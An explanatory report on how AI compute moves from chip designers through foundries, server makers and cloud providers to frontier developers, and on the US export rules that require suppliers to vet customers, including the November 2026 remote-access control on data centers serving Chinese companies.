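# Export controls and customer vetting by AI chip and cloud suppliers

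## How computing power reaches an AI developer

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models depend on compute, the processing power that specialized chips supply. A few companies design these chips, others manufacture them and build them into servers, and cloud providers rent out their use from large data centers. Because there are so few suppliers, their choice of customers affects who can become a frontier developer, a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, limits that choice by writing and enforcing rules on which chips a company may send abroad, to whom and for what purpose. The rules also require sellers to learn something about their buyers. How much a seller can learn depends on its place in a long chain of contracts.

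A developer needs computing power both to train a model and to run it. In training, thousands of networked chips work for weeks or months to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Running the model, called inference, means applying the finished weights to users' requests, and it continues for as long as the model has users. The same chips can do both, so a supplier cannot tell from an order alone which use the customer intends, although a very large order of tightly networked machines hints at training.

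OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, split its computing power in 2025 roughly evenly between running models and research and development, which includes training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the chip industry, also estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training runs that produce finished models. Final training runs therefore seem to use a minority of the compute that OpenAI pays for.

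### From the designer to the data center

Nvidia, a company in Santa Clara, California, designs the typical AI chip but does not manufacture it. AMD, an American competitor, works the same way. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and installs them mainly in its own data centers. Amazon also has its own line, called Trainium.

Nvidia is by far the largest of these designers. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) records that on 17 November 2026 the company reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October, about twice as much as a year earlier, including $107.6 billion from data centers. Its share of the world's compute is known only from estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Nvidia's sales up to the end of 2025 at more than 13 million "H100 equivalents", a unit that expresses the on-paper speed of any AI chip as a number of Nvidia's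 H100s, a model from 2022. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world total was around 20 million in May 2026. Although the dates differ slightly, the two figures suggest that about two-thirds of the world's AI compute, perhaps more, runs on Nvidia's designs.

Nvidia sends its design to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, which is a business that makes chips to other companies' designs. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) cites figures from the research firm TrendForce showing that TSMC held a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026. The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) adds that Samsung of South Korea came second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%, and that demand for AI servers helped to fill all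 of TSMC's most sought-after production lines. These shares cover contract chips of every kind, including those for phones and televisions, so they measure TSMC's hold on AI chips only indirectly. Another indication is that high-performance computing, a category somewhat broader than AI, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*.

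The contract at this stage is between TSMC and the designer. TSMC can turn a designer away, but it has no contract with the companies that will later own or use the chip. The designer has to reserve production far ahead. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that by the end of October 2026 Nvidia had committed to $390 billion of future supply and capacity, more than three times the figure six months earlier, and that multiyear orders for memory accounted for most of the latest increase.

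The chip next goes to a server maker. Dell and Super Micro in the United States, and Foxconn and Quanta in Taiwan, mount AI chips on boards, add networking and cooling, and sell complete machines. From this stage on, the chip designer has less information about who buys its chips. In its quarterly report for May to July 2026, Nvidia (2026) separates direct customers, who buy from Nvidia, from indirect customers, who buy through them. The direct customers include server makers, distributors, cloud providers and some AI developers. Three direct customers, which Nvidia does not name, supplied 16%, 15% and 13% of its revenue in the first half of its financial year. Nvidia can only estimate its sales to indirect customers, using purchase orders, product specifications, its own sales data and other sources.

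Nvidia often sells chips to companies that will not be the ones using them. Customers with headquarters in Taiwan accounted for $27 billion of its revenue from May to July, or 28% of the total, but few of those chips were for use by Taiwanese companies, which were mostly building machines for others. For the financial year that ended in January 2026, Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data center revenue from Taiwan-based customers traced back to end customers in the United States and Europe. This is ordinary commerce, but it means that an outsider often can't learn much about who will use the chips, or where, from knowing which company Nvidia invoiced.

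Some servers go straight from the maker to a data center. Others pass through a distributor, which buys machines from several makers and resells them, and sometimes through a second reseller. Each resale adds a contract to which Nvidia is not a party. Each seller knows its own buyer but may not know who that buyer resells to. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged to the US Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said this happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*. He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything.

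Any company in the chain can refuse its own customers, but refusing their customers is harder, so a chip designer has less power to block a buyer with each resale. Nvidia can put a company on a no-sale list, as Huang said it did with Megaspeed, a customer that is now under investigation for smuggling and denies wrongdoing. But Nvidia also tells investors that it lacks "physical control of our products after sale" and has to rely on the compliance programs of its customers and partners.

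### Buying chips and renting them

Most frontier developers rent all their computing power from cloud providers. A provider buys the servers, installs them in a data center with enough electricity and cooling, and sells access to them over a network. The developer signs a contract with the provider and can work from another city or country. In 2024, renting an H100 for a year cost a little over $2 an hour, down from about $3 in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Large developers sign longer contracts and probably pay less.

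A cloud provider keeps the hardware it rents out, so it can end a customer's access without having to recover anything. It also has a continuing record of who holds the account, who pays and how many chips are in use. A chip seller has that kind of leverage only until delivery. The cloud provider's records may not show whether the account holder is acting for somebody else, or what a customer is computing on the chips. Export rules were developed for shipments of goods, and a rental moves no chip across a border. Congress is considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that could bar cloud services to any company with a Chinese parent.

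Ownership at this layer is about as concentrated as manufacturing. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and Google owned the most because of its TPUs. These very large operators, known as hyperscalers, spent $60.1 billion with Nvidia in the quarter to October 2026. Nvidia's other data center customers spent $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, Tom's Hardware reports. They include industrial firms, other enterprises and "neoclouds" such as CoreWeave, which are younger companies that rent out mainly AI chips.

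Five developers stand out for the amount of compute they use, and all five belong to American companies or are independent American companies themselves. Epoch AI has traced where each gets its compute and Epoch AI has estimated how much each was using in December 2025:

| Developer | Main sources of compute in 2026 | Compute in use, December 2025, in millions of H100 equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
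| OpenAI | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) |
| Google DeepMind | Google, its parent | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) |
| Anthropic | Rents from Amazon and Google, and since 2026 also from SpaceX and CoreWeave | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta, its parent | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX, its parent | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) |

The ranges are wide because the available data is incomplete. OpenAI has published its total electrical capacity, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI could work out a number of chips from that figure. Anthropic has not published its capacity, so the estimate for it starts from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its own investors. For Google and Meta, it is hard to separate the compute used for frontier models from the compute used to rank advertisements.

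OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so their suppliers could in principle cut off their access. Several of those suppliers are also their competitors. Google rents chips to Anthropic while its DeepMind unit trains rival models, and SpaceX, whose SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. Renting also means that the biggest users of Nvidia's chips don't buy them directly from Nvidia. Nvidia tells investors that one "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful part of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI thinks this is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words.

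The supply chain can continue past the developer when a cloud provider runs the developer's model for its own customers. Microsoft does this with OpenAI's models in its own data centers, using compute that may equal as much as a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. In such cases the cloud provider deals with the user, and the developer may have no operational control over the chips that run its model.

The middle estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, compared with a world total of around 20 million a few months later. Most AI compute was therefore used for something other than frontier development. If one supplier refused a developer, plenty of other capacity would still exist, though the same few companies own most of it. Chinese developers, whose models include DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, are in a different position because US rules restrict the sale of advanced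 chips to them.

### Licenses, customer checks and diversion

To ship a controlled chip, the seller needs an export license, which is government permission to send an item to a given place, buyer or use. Since February 2026, the US government has granted Nvidia licenses to send small numbers of the H200, an older data center chip, to specific customers in China, provided the chips first go through an inspection in the United States. A license does not guarantee sales. The Chinese government restricted the purchases, and Nvidia reports that the H200s it did ship brought in less than 1% of its data center revenue from May to July.

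Know-your-customer checks, a term from banking, are the steps a seller takes to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product. A chip seller might trace a buyer's parent company, confirm that the delivery address is a real data center, and ask whether the building has enough power for the machines on order. The seller has reason to ask more if a newly founded firm wants thousands of chips and cannot say where it will install them. A cloud provider can ask a renter similar questions, and can check bank details and patterns of use instead of a delivery address.

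These checks exist to prevent diversion, the movement of a lawfully sold chip to a buyer, place or use that the rules do not allow. An honest server maker may legally sell to a licensed or unrestricted buyer, and the breach may come two or three resales later. It can also come after delivery. Huang told the senators that servers often stay in their boxes at a data center for weeks or months before anyone sets them up. During that time the chips are not running, and a visitor who counts the unopened boxes cannot be sure what is inside.

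### Whom should suppliers serve?

People who agree on all of this still disagree about what suppliers should do. Some want American companies to sell as widely as the law permits, because they think buyers who cannot get American chips will build on competitors' chips instead. Nvidia makes a version of this argument when it tells investors that its exclusion from China's data centers has helped competitors challenge it worldwide. Others want suppliers to refuse all Chinese developers and take responsibility for chips that reach them through resellers. A third group cares less about nationality than about what the models can do, and wants suppliers to vet every frontier developer for safety, including the American companies that are now their best customers.

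These positions also differ on who should decide which customers suppliers serve. A supplier knows its customers better than any official does, but it earns money from each sale. BIS can forbid a shipment, but it sees mostly what sellers report to it. Congress can rewrite the rules for both. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Huang said "no company alone can stop smuggling" and asked for a partnership between industry and government. At the same hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting profit ahead of national security for years and asked why the government had let it happen.

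## What US export rules require suppliers to check

BIS controls AI chips through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technology with both military and civilian uses. Its first rule on these chips, in 2022, depended mainly on how powerful a chip was and which country it was going to. Buyers and sellers found ways around it, and BIS responded with rules that mean suppliers must also find out who owns the buyer, who designed the chip and, since 19 November 2026, who rents the computing power after delivery.

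The regulations cover exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and "in-country transfers", in which an item gets a new user or a new use within a single foreign country. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can also control foreign-made items, including chips that have never been in the United States, if their maker used certain American technology or equipment, as TSMC does. A server maker in Taiwan or a data center in Malaysia can therefore break US export law without dealing with an American company.

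### Four years of closing gaps

The rule of 7 October 2022 restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China. It came with two new foreign direct product rules and restrictions on supplying Chinese supercomputers (Mondaq, *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China*, 2022). The rule covered a chip only if it could both compute and exchange data with other chips quickly, so Nvidia could offer Chinese customers the H800, a version of the H100 with the same computing speed but slower connections to other chips. Because the rule depended on the chips' destination, a Chinese company could still buy them through a subsidiary abroad.

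BIS addressed both problems in October 2023. It dropped the test of connection speed and set limits on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The main limit is 4,800, according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023). An H100's TPP is more than three times that. A lower limit of 1,600 applies to chips with high performance for their area, to stop buyers from getting around the rule by combining many small chips.

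The same package introduced the headquarters test, on which most of the later rules depend. A seller needs a license to supply controlled chips, anywhere in the world, to a restricted-country company, meaning one that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS wanted to stop firms in these countries from obtaining chips through their foreign subsidiaries and branches (Mondaq, *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions*, 2023). BIS also began to require licenses for shipments to about two dozen countries where it feared diversion, including Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), though it generally expected to approve those applications.

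A company from a restricted country could still rent time on chips owned by others. BIS knew this in 2023, when it asked for public comments on how to treat cloud services used to train AI, as Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls On Advanced Semiconductors* (2023) notes. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, which were not on the new list of countries, became some of the world's largest importers of advanced AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sheppard, links that growth to data centers that sold computing power to Chinese companies, and probably to some smuggling.

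In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued two more rules. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) concerned chips that Chinese companies design and have a foreign foundry make. It required foundries, and the companies that package and test finished chips, to presume that an advanced logic chip was a controlled data center chip. They could overcome the presumption if the designer had "approved" or "authorized" status under the rules. Otherwise, a qualifying foundry or packager could verify the number of transistors, which roughly indicates how powerful the chip can be.

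The other was the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. It allowed each customer 26.9 million TPP per year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license. It also placed controls on the weights of some AI models. Industry and allied governments protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a note by another law firm. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that BIS would not enforce the rule, but it remained in the regulations for another 18 months.

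In May 2025, BIS gave suppliers guidance on "red flags" (warning signs). It advised exporters to look more closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, according to the National Law Review article. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance on subsidiaries, which the headquarters test had covered since 2023. Between these dates, it relaxed its policy on H200-class chips for China, under conditions listed in the Federal Register (2026).

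Such guidance has legal weight because of how export law defines knowledge. Many of the rules apply only when a seller knows that an item is going to a forbidden user or use. Knowledge includes being aware that this is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness from warning signs the seller ignored. A company therefore cannot protect itself by avoiding questions. Before November 2026, however, there was no explicit rule about what a chip seller had to learn about its customer's own customers.

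### The data center control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out such a rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies at once while BIS takes comments. The BIS press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for a Commerce Department rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it. The rule and the press release use "super intelligence" to mean AI because of an executive order on terminology.

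The main provision is a new section of the regulations, 744.24. Suppose a server maker in Taiwan wants to sell machines to a data center in Norway, and the data center rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company. Norway is not on any list of risky destinations and the data center's owner is Norwegian, so the server maker could previously have treated this as an ordinary sale. Now it needs a license if it has knowledge that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to or for restricted-country companies. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' TPP, which is about 15.8 million for the 1,000 H100s.

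No license exception applies here, so exporters must apply for a license. BIS reviews applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial it applies to most direct sales to China. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) interprets this as a willingness to issue licenses, but notes that BIS has not disclosed the factors it will consider.

The control also applies after delivery. If the Norwegian data center had no Chinese customers when it bought the machines but takes one on a year later, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, and the data center itself needs a license. This applies even if the chips do not move and the data center was not a party to the original sale. A supplier that ships without a license has to tell the buyer about this requirement.

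WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the power to do all of this. BIS had long advised that its regulations didn't cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user, and it had supported a bill in Congress that would give it authority over remote access. BIS connects the rental to a kind of transaction it already regulates by calling a change of use a transfer. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether the existing statute lets BIS control a service to this extent.

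The new control does not cover data centers in the United States. According to the National Law Review analysis, chips in an American building have not been exported because they have not left the country, and the regulations define in-country transfers as changes within a foreign country. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s in Virginia would therefore not trigger section 744.24, though the same rental in Norway would. In a separate measure, the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities.

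### How many chips make 12 million TPP

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 989 × 16, or just over 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but each operation counts for half as much, so the TPP stays the same. The definition multiplies speed by bit length so that a designer cannot change a chip's rating by quoting its speed at a different precision.

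Dividing 12 million by 15,832, the figure that the National Law Review article uses, gives 757.96. A data center therefore crosses the threshold with its 758th H100. For the B200, a newer Nvidia chip that performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the result is 333.3, so 333 chips stay below the threshold and 334 exceed it. The same analysis works out the numbers for other hardware:

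| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

TPP does not measure memory or how well a customer's software uses the chip. The H100 and the H200 therefore have the same TPP rating, even though the H200 has more and faster memory, which makes it better at running large models.

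WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low". It is less than half the yearly allowance in the AI Diffusion Rule, although the allowance limited what a customer could buy without a license and the new threshold limits how much access a data center can give to restricted-country companies. It is also far below the 10 megawatts in the May 2025 guidance. OpenAI's fleet used about 1.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, based on figures for the end of 2025, and 758 H100s would draw about 0.8 megawatts at that rate.

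A developer with 758 H100s, just below the threshold, could do the computation used to train DeepSeek's V3 model in about 153 days. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in December 2024 that the training took 2.788 million GPU-hours (hours of work by a single chip) on H800s, which compute as fast as H100s. DeepSeek used a larger cluster and finished sooner. The GPU-hour figure excludes the earlier research and trial runs.

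A Chinese developer could therefore repeat the final training of a strong 2024 model in about five months without any data center needing a license under section 744.24. Keeping up with the frontier this way looks much harder, because in December 2025 OpenAI alone was using about 2,300 times as much compute as the threshold allows.

TPP is a rate, so the threshold limits how many chips a customer can use at once but not for how long. On a literal reading, a data center stays below the threshold if it rents out 750 H100s for a year but exceeds it if it rents out 800 for a week, even though the year-long rental provides almost 50 times as much computing.

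Dividing the chips among several buildings does not necessarily keep an operator under the limit. BIS adds together the capacity of "linked data centers", which it defines as sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough. Large cloud providers routinely run their sites this way, so the limit may apply to a provider's whole region or even its worldwide network. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves restricted-country customers from the rest.

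It is less clear whether BIS adds together the computing power of separate customers. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s from the same data center, each is well below the threshold, but together they exceed it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds no clear answer in the rule. A cautious operator would count them together, since the control covers access for "companies" in the plural. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), however, advises clients to track computing power for each customer group.

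### Customers behind customers

The rule also covers indirect access. Suppose the Norwegian data center rents its chips to a software company in Singapore with no Chinese owners. According to BIS's explanation of the rule, quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rental is controlled if the Singaporean company is training models for a company from a restricted country, taking part in such training, or providing models to such a company.

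Providing models is the broadest of these activities. Many companies rent chips, run a model on them and sell access to it, and some of their users may be Chinese firms. A data center normally has no reason to know who those users are. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that, to collect this information, data centers will need new contract terms with their customers, and those customers will need new terms with their own users.

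A note to section 744.24 covers the supplier's checks, and the National Law Review analysis treats this note as the center of the rule. To show that it lacks knowledge of a forbidden use, a supplier must obtain information about the data center's own know-your-customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. Those checks must establish whether any customer is owned or controlled, directly or indirectly, by someone in a restricted country. BIS included control as well as ownership so that companies could not avoid the rule through restructurings or spin-offs.

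The checks therefore go further than the license requirement. Whether a license is needed depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. A Singaporean firm with a large Chinese minority investor might not need one, but the data center still has to find out about the stake and consider whether it amounts to control. Holland & Knight thinks the note may stretch the meaning of "ultimate parent" to cover such cases. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the license requirement as covering companies under Chinese ownership or control, which is broader than the wording in BIS's summary.

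If the data center cannot or will not provide the information, BIS treats this as a warning sign and presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. The supplier can overcome the presumption only by resolving the doubt before it ships. In the earlier example, the Taiwanese server maker would ask the Norwegian data center for its screening records. If the data center answered that its customer list was confidential, the server maker would have to get assurance another way, apply for a license or give up the sale. Previously, BIS would have had to argue that the refusal, together with other facts, made a forbidden use highly probable.

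A supplier that asked few questions used to run a moderate legal risk and keep its customer. Under this presumption, an unanswered question is now evidence against the supplier. The presumption works best when the supplier deals directly with the data center, because both know what information they must exchange. When Nvidia sells through server makers and distributors, it will probably have to rely on them to collect the screening records. A supplier can't request this information from a data center if it doesn't know which one will receive its chips.

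BIS can also write to a company to tell it that particular shipments need a license because of the risk of diversion. After receiving such a letter, the company can no longer claim it was unaware of the requirement.

### New destinations and chip designers

A separate part of the rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS considers the risk of diversion through these countries higher than normal. It will judge applications case by case, considering how effective each country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting other officials. BIS has also threatened import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system for governments that tolerate evasion.

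This license requirement doesn't apply if the final recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, but the exporter has to report to BIS every month. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the reports include every party to the transaction and its parent companies, the final destination, and the name, TPP and quantity of each product. Over time, they should give BIS a fairly detailed record of American-owned AI hardware in the five countries.

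The exemption does not cover the data center control. An American cloud provider can bring chips into Malaysia without a license, but it needs one to rent more than 12 million TPP of those chips to companies from restricted countries.

Law firms disagree about whether the license requirement for shipments to the UAE is new. Holland & Knight presents it as new, while the *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* note describes it as a continuation of favorable treatment that BIS introduced in July 2026. Under that treatment, most shipments need a license, which BIS presumes it will approve, and shipments to recipients on a list of approved entities need none. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) also traces the arrangement to the July rule. This second account fits the history better, since BIS already required licenses for the UAE in October 2023. BIS now names the UAE separately, apparently because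 the July rule removed it from the country groups to which the general requirement applies.

The new rule also tightens the foundry checks of January 2025. Designers with headquarters or owners in the five new countries, China or other countries of concern can no longer rely on a transistor count to show that their chip is harmless, and generally need approved or authorized status. If a designer has neither status, foundries and packagers also need a license to ship certain advanced chips to any destination. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for designers in countries that do not qualify for authorized status, including Israel, unless BIS has already approved them. TSMC and its competitors must therefore check who owns the companies whose designs they make and where those companies are based, much as server makers must check data centers.

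### The February deadline and the recommender exception

Data centers that were already serving restricted-country companies when the rule appeared have 90 days to obtain a license if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates that the period ends on 17 February 2027, and stresses that data centers must have the license by then, not just have applied for it. Operators that miss the deadline will "face future export restrictions", a phrase BIS does not explain. It probably means they would have trouble buying more American chips.

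The provision applies to data centers that provide a "significant volume" of computing power, and BIS does not define this term either. A&O Shearman and WilmerHale both think it probably means more than 12 million TPP, in line with the main control. WilmerHale adds that BIS has not said which prohibition a data center would be violating if it carried on. Companies can send comments until 19 January 2027, but the rule applies in the meantime. Only shipments that were on their way on 19 November can still arrive under the old terms, and they have 30 days to do so.

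Computing for "commercial recommender systems" needs no license. Online shops and social media companies use this software to rank, filter or suggest products and content, and BIS does not consider it the same kind of threat to national security. The exception covers only systems that companies design and use exclusively for this purpose, and it excludes anything that generates new text, images, audio, video or software. A cluster that a social media company uses both to rank videos and to train a chatbot would not qualify. The supplier must also report the customer, the amount of computing power and its own checks to BIS.

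The rule is inconsistent about how long the exception lasts. Katten points to a passage in BIS's explanatory text that lets operators serving recommender systems continue for 90 days but requires a license after that. The regulation itself sets no time limit on the exception. BIS also writes in its summary that the license requirement "will not apply" to these systems, so the passage looks more like a drafting mistake than a hidden deadline. Katten still advises companies to confirm that the exception is available before they rely on it, which seems sensible because a company that relies on it wrongly could lose access to chips in February.

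### What the 2023 rule already covered

The headquarters test of October 2023 required a license to export chips "for an entity" from a restricted country. BIS now maintains that this wording has always covered chips for a data center where such a company was the exclusive or primary remote user, meaning it used more than 50% of the computing power. On this reading, many data centers in Southeast Asia received their chips unlawfully, if the suppliers knew who would use them. BIS urges companies in violation to report themselves.

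Two controls apply, and they cover different data centers. If a Chinese company rents 60 of the 100 H100s at a small site, the older control applies as BIS reads it, because the company is the majority user. The new control does not apply, because 60 H100s are far below 12 million TPP. If a Chinese company rents 1,000 of the 100,000 H100s at a large site, it triggers the new control, but it is not the majority user because it has only 1% of the capacity.

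The wording gives BIS some support, because "for" can naturally describe shipping a chip to a Malaysian company for the benefit of a Chinese one. BIS's older advice that computing services fell outside the regulations applied to the service, not to the sale of the hardware. BIS could therefore argue that even though the data center was allowed to rent out its chips, the supplier was not allowed to ship them for that purpose.

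BIS's past conduct makes the claim harder to accept. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, reports that BIS said in 2009 that providing computing capacity was not subject to the regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014. Wiley concludes that before November 2026 US controls did not stop data centers from providing this capacity remotely. When BIS wrote the words "for an entity" in 2023, it asked the public how it should deal with rented computing. It would have had less reason to ask if the rule already covered the largest renters. BIS later supported legislation that would give it authority over remote access. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "significant but contestable", and the National Law Review article treats the new reading as retroactive.

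The disagreement makes it harder for a supplier that sold to such a data center in 2024 to decide whether to report the sale. Reporting could reduce a penalty, but would also mean treating the sale as a violation when many lawyers believed it was legal at the time. Katten presents BIS's reading as a confirmation of the existing requirement, but still recommends that companies speak to a lawyer before they report themselves.

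## The case for selling American chips widely

BIS decides many sensitive sales case by case, so its officials have to judge which sales help the United States. Nvidia, its chief executive Jensen Huang and several officials in the second Trump administration want American companies to sell to most of the world. They accept that some buyers are too dangerous to supply, but they think each refusal risks sending the buyer to Huawei, the Chinese electronics company whose AI chips compete with Nvidia's.

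Huang gave the company's version of the argument to House members on 1 December 2026, in remarks printed in The Business Times' *‘I take full responsibility’*. David Sacks, then the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, had made a similar case in 2025, as had two of his colleagues. Together, their statements give an argument with five premises:

1. Developers build on the chips they can get.
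2. Software written for one family of chips is costly to move to another, so an early sale tends to bring later ones.
3. Revenue from sales pays for the research that keeps American chips ahead.
4. When American companies refuse a customer, Huawei gains the customer and the money.
5. The more the world relies on American chips, the more influence Washington has over who gets advanced computing power.

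If all five are true, American companies should sell to as many buyers as national security allows.

### How a sale could lead to influence

If a university in Brazil buys Nvidia chips, its students learn Nvidia's programming tools, and the companies they later found will probably buy Nvidia chips too. If the university could get only Huawei chips, Huawei would benefit in the same way. Sacks wanted the American "technology stack", from chips to models and applications, to become the world's standard. According to the trade site CIO Dive, he told an audience in June 2025 that if Huawei is everywhere in five years with "80% market share, that means we lost". Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025) reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, also said that winning the AI race comes down to market share.

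Nvidia extends the argument to models. In a statement quoted in Yeni Safak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*, it argued that if the world's cloud providers rely on foreign chips, the models and applications will be foreign too. The link between chips and models looks weaker than that. DeepSeek trained V3, a Chinese model that competes with American ones, on Nvidia's H800s. A country could buy only American chips and run mostly Chinese models on them.

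The premise about research funding is plausible for Nvidia's business as a whole but weaker when applied to any one customer. When Nvidia can sell every chip it can get made, a chip it withholds from one buyer goes to another, and its research budget stays the same. Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed to this scarcity in December 2025, when she asked why Nvidia wanted to favor Chinese manufacturers over American companies that needed the chips. The premise would matter more if supply caught up with demand.

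Huang told the House members that restrictions on American suppliers can give Huawei a "protected home market" where it can grow and develop its own standards before expanding abroad. Chinese developers who cannot buy Nvidia's chips have to buy Huawei's. Those purchases fund better chips, and the developers' engineers find and fix the faults in Huawei's software. Krishnan used the same reasoning to defend sales of older chips to China. He argued that they take revenue from Huawei and so slow its progress, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025).

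The last premise connects sales to foreign policy. Huang believes that if American technology sets the standard for AI infrastructure, the US government will be better able to shape who gets the most advanced technology. Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said it would be "a really, really big problem" if most countries ran on a stack that was not American and might be an adversary's, in remarks reported by the risk-data firm Kharon.

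A chip seller loses most of its leverage at delivery, so Washington's influence would come mainly from its control over future sales, repairs and software updates. That influence also depends on a credible threat to refuse them, but refusals can give customers a reason to find another supplier.

Huang compares the situation to 5G mobile networks, where he thinks the United States mistakenly ceded leadership to China. The comparison shows why governments care who builds infrastructure, since replacing a network is slow and expensive, but it is weaker evidence against export controls. The United States had no large maker of 5G network equipment, so Huawei's success in that market did not come from American suppliers refusing to sell.

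### The policies that follow

The Trump administration began by dropping the AI Diffusion Rule. Sacks objected that it had created a "huge global regulatory regime", and a BIS spokesperson called it too complex and bureaucratic, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. In July 2025, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14320*, which made the worldwide adoption of American AI technology a policy goal.

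The Commerce Department carries out the order through an export program. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), William Kimmitt, the under secretary for international trade, justified the program on the grounds that the United States can stay ahead in AI only if it can sell its AI to allies. Groups of companies, called consortia, apply to have the government promote their products as a package. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires each package to cover five layers: hardware and cloud services, data systems, models, cybersecurity, and applications. An American company must lead the consortium. No member, subcontractor or local partner may come from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China, or have a majority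 owner from one.

The package requirement partly addresses the problem that American chips can run Chinese models. The Commerce Department will not accept a package that contains an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from a Chinese developer. In exceptional cases it will accept a foreign company as the main supplier of hardware or models, but only in that company's home country. A French developer could therefore be the main supplier of models in a package for France, but not in one for Brazil.

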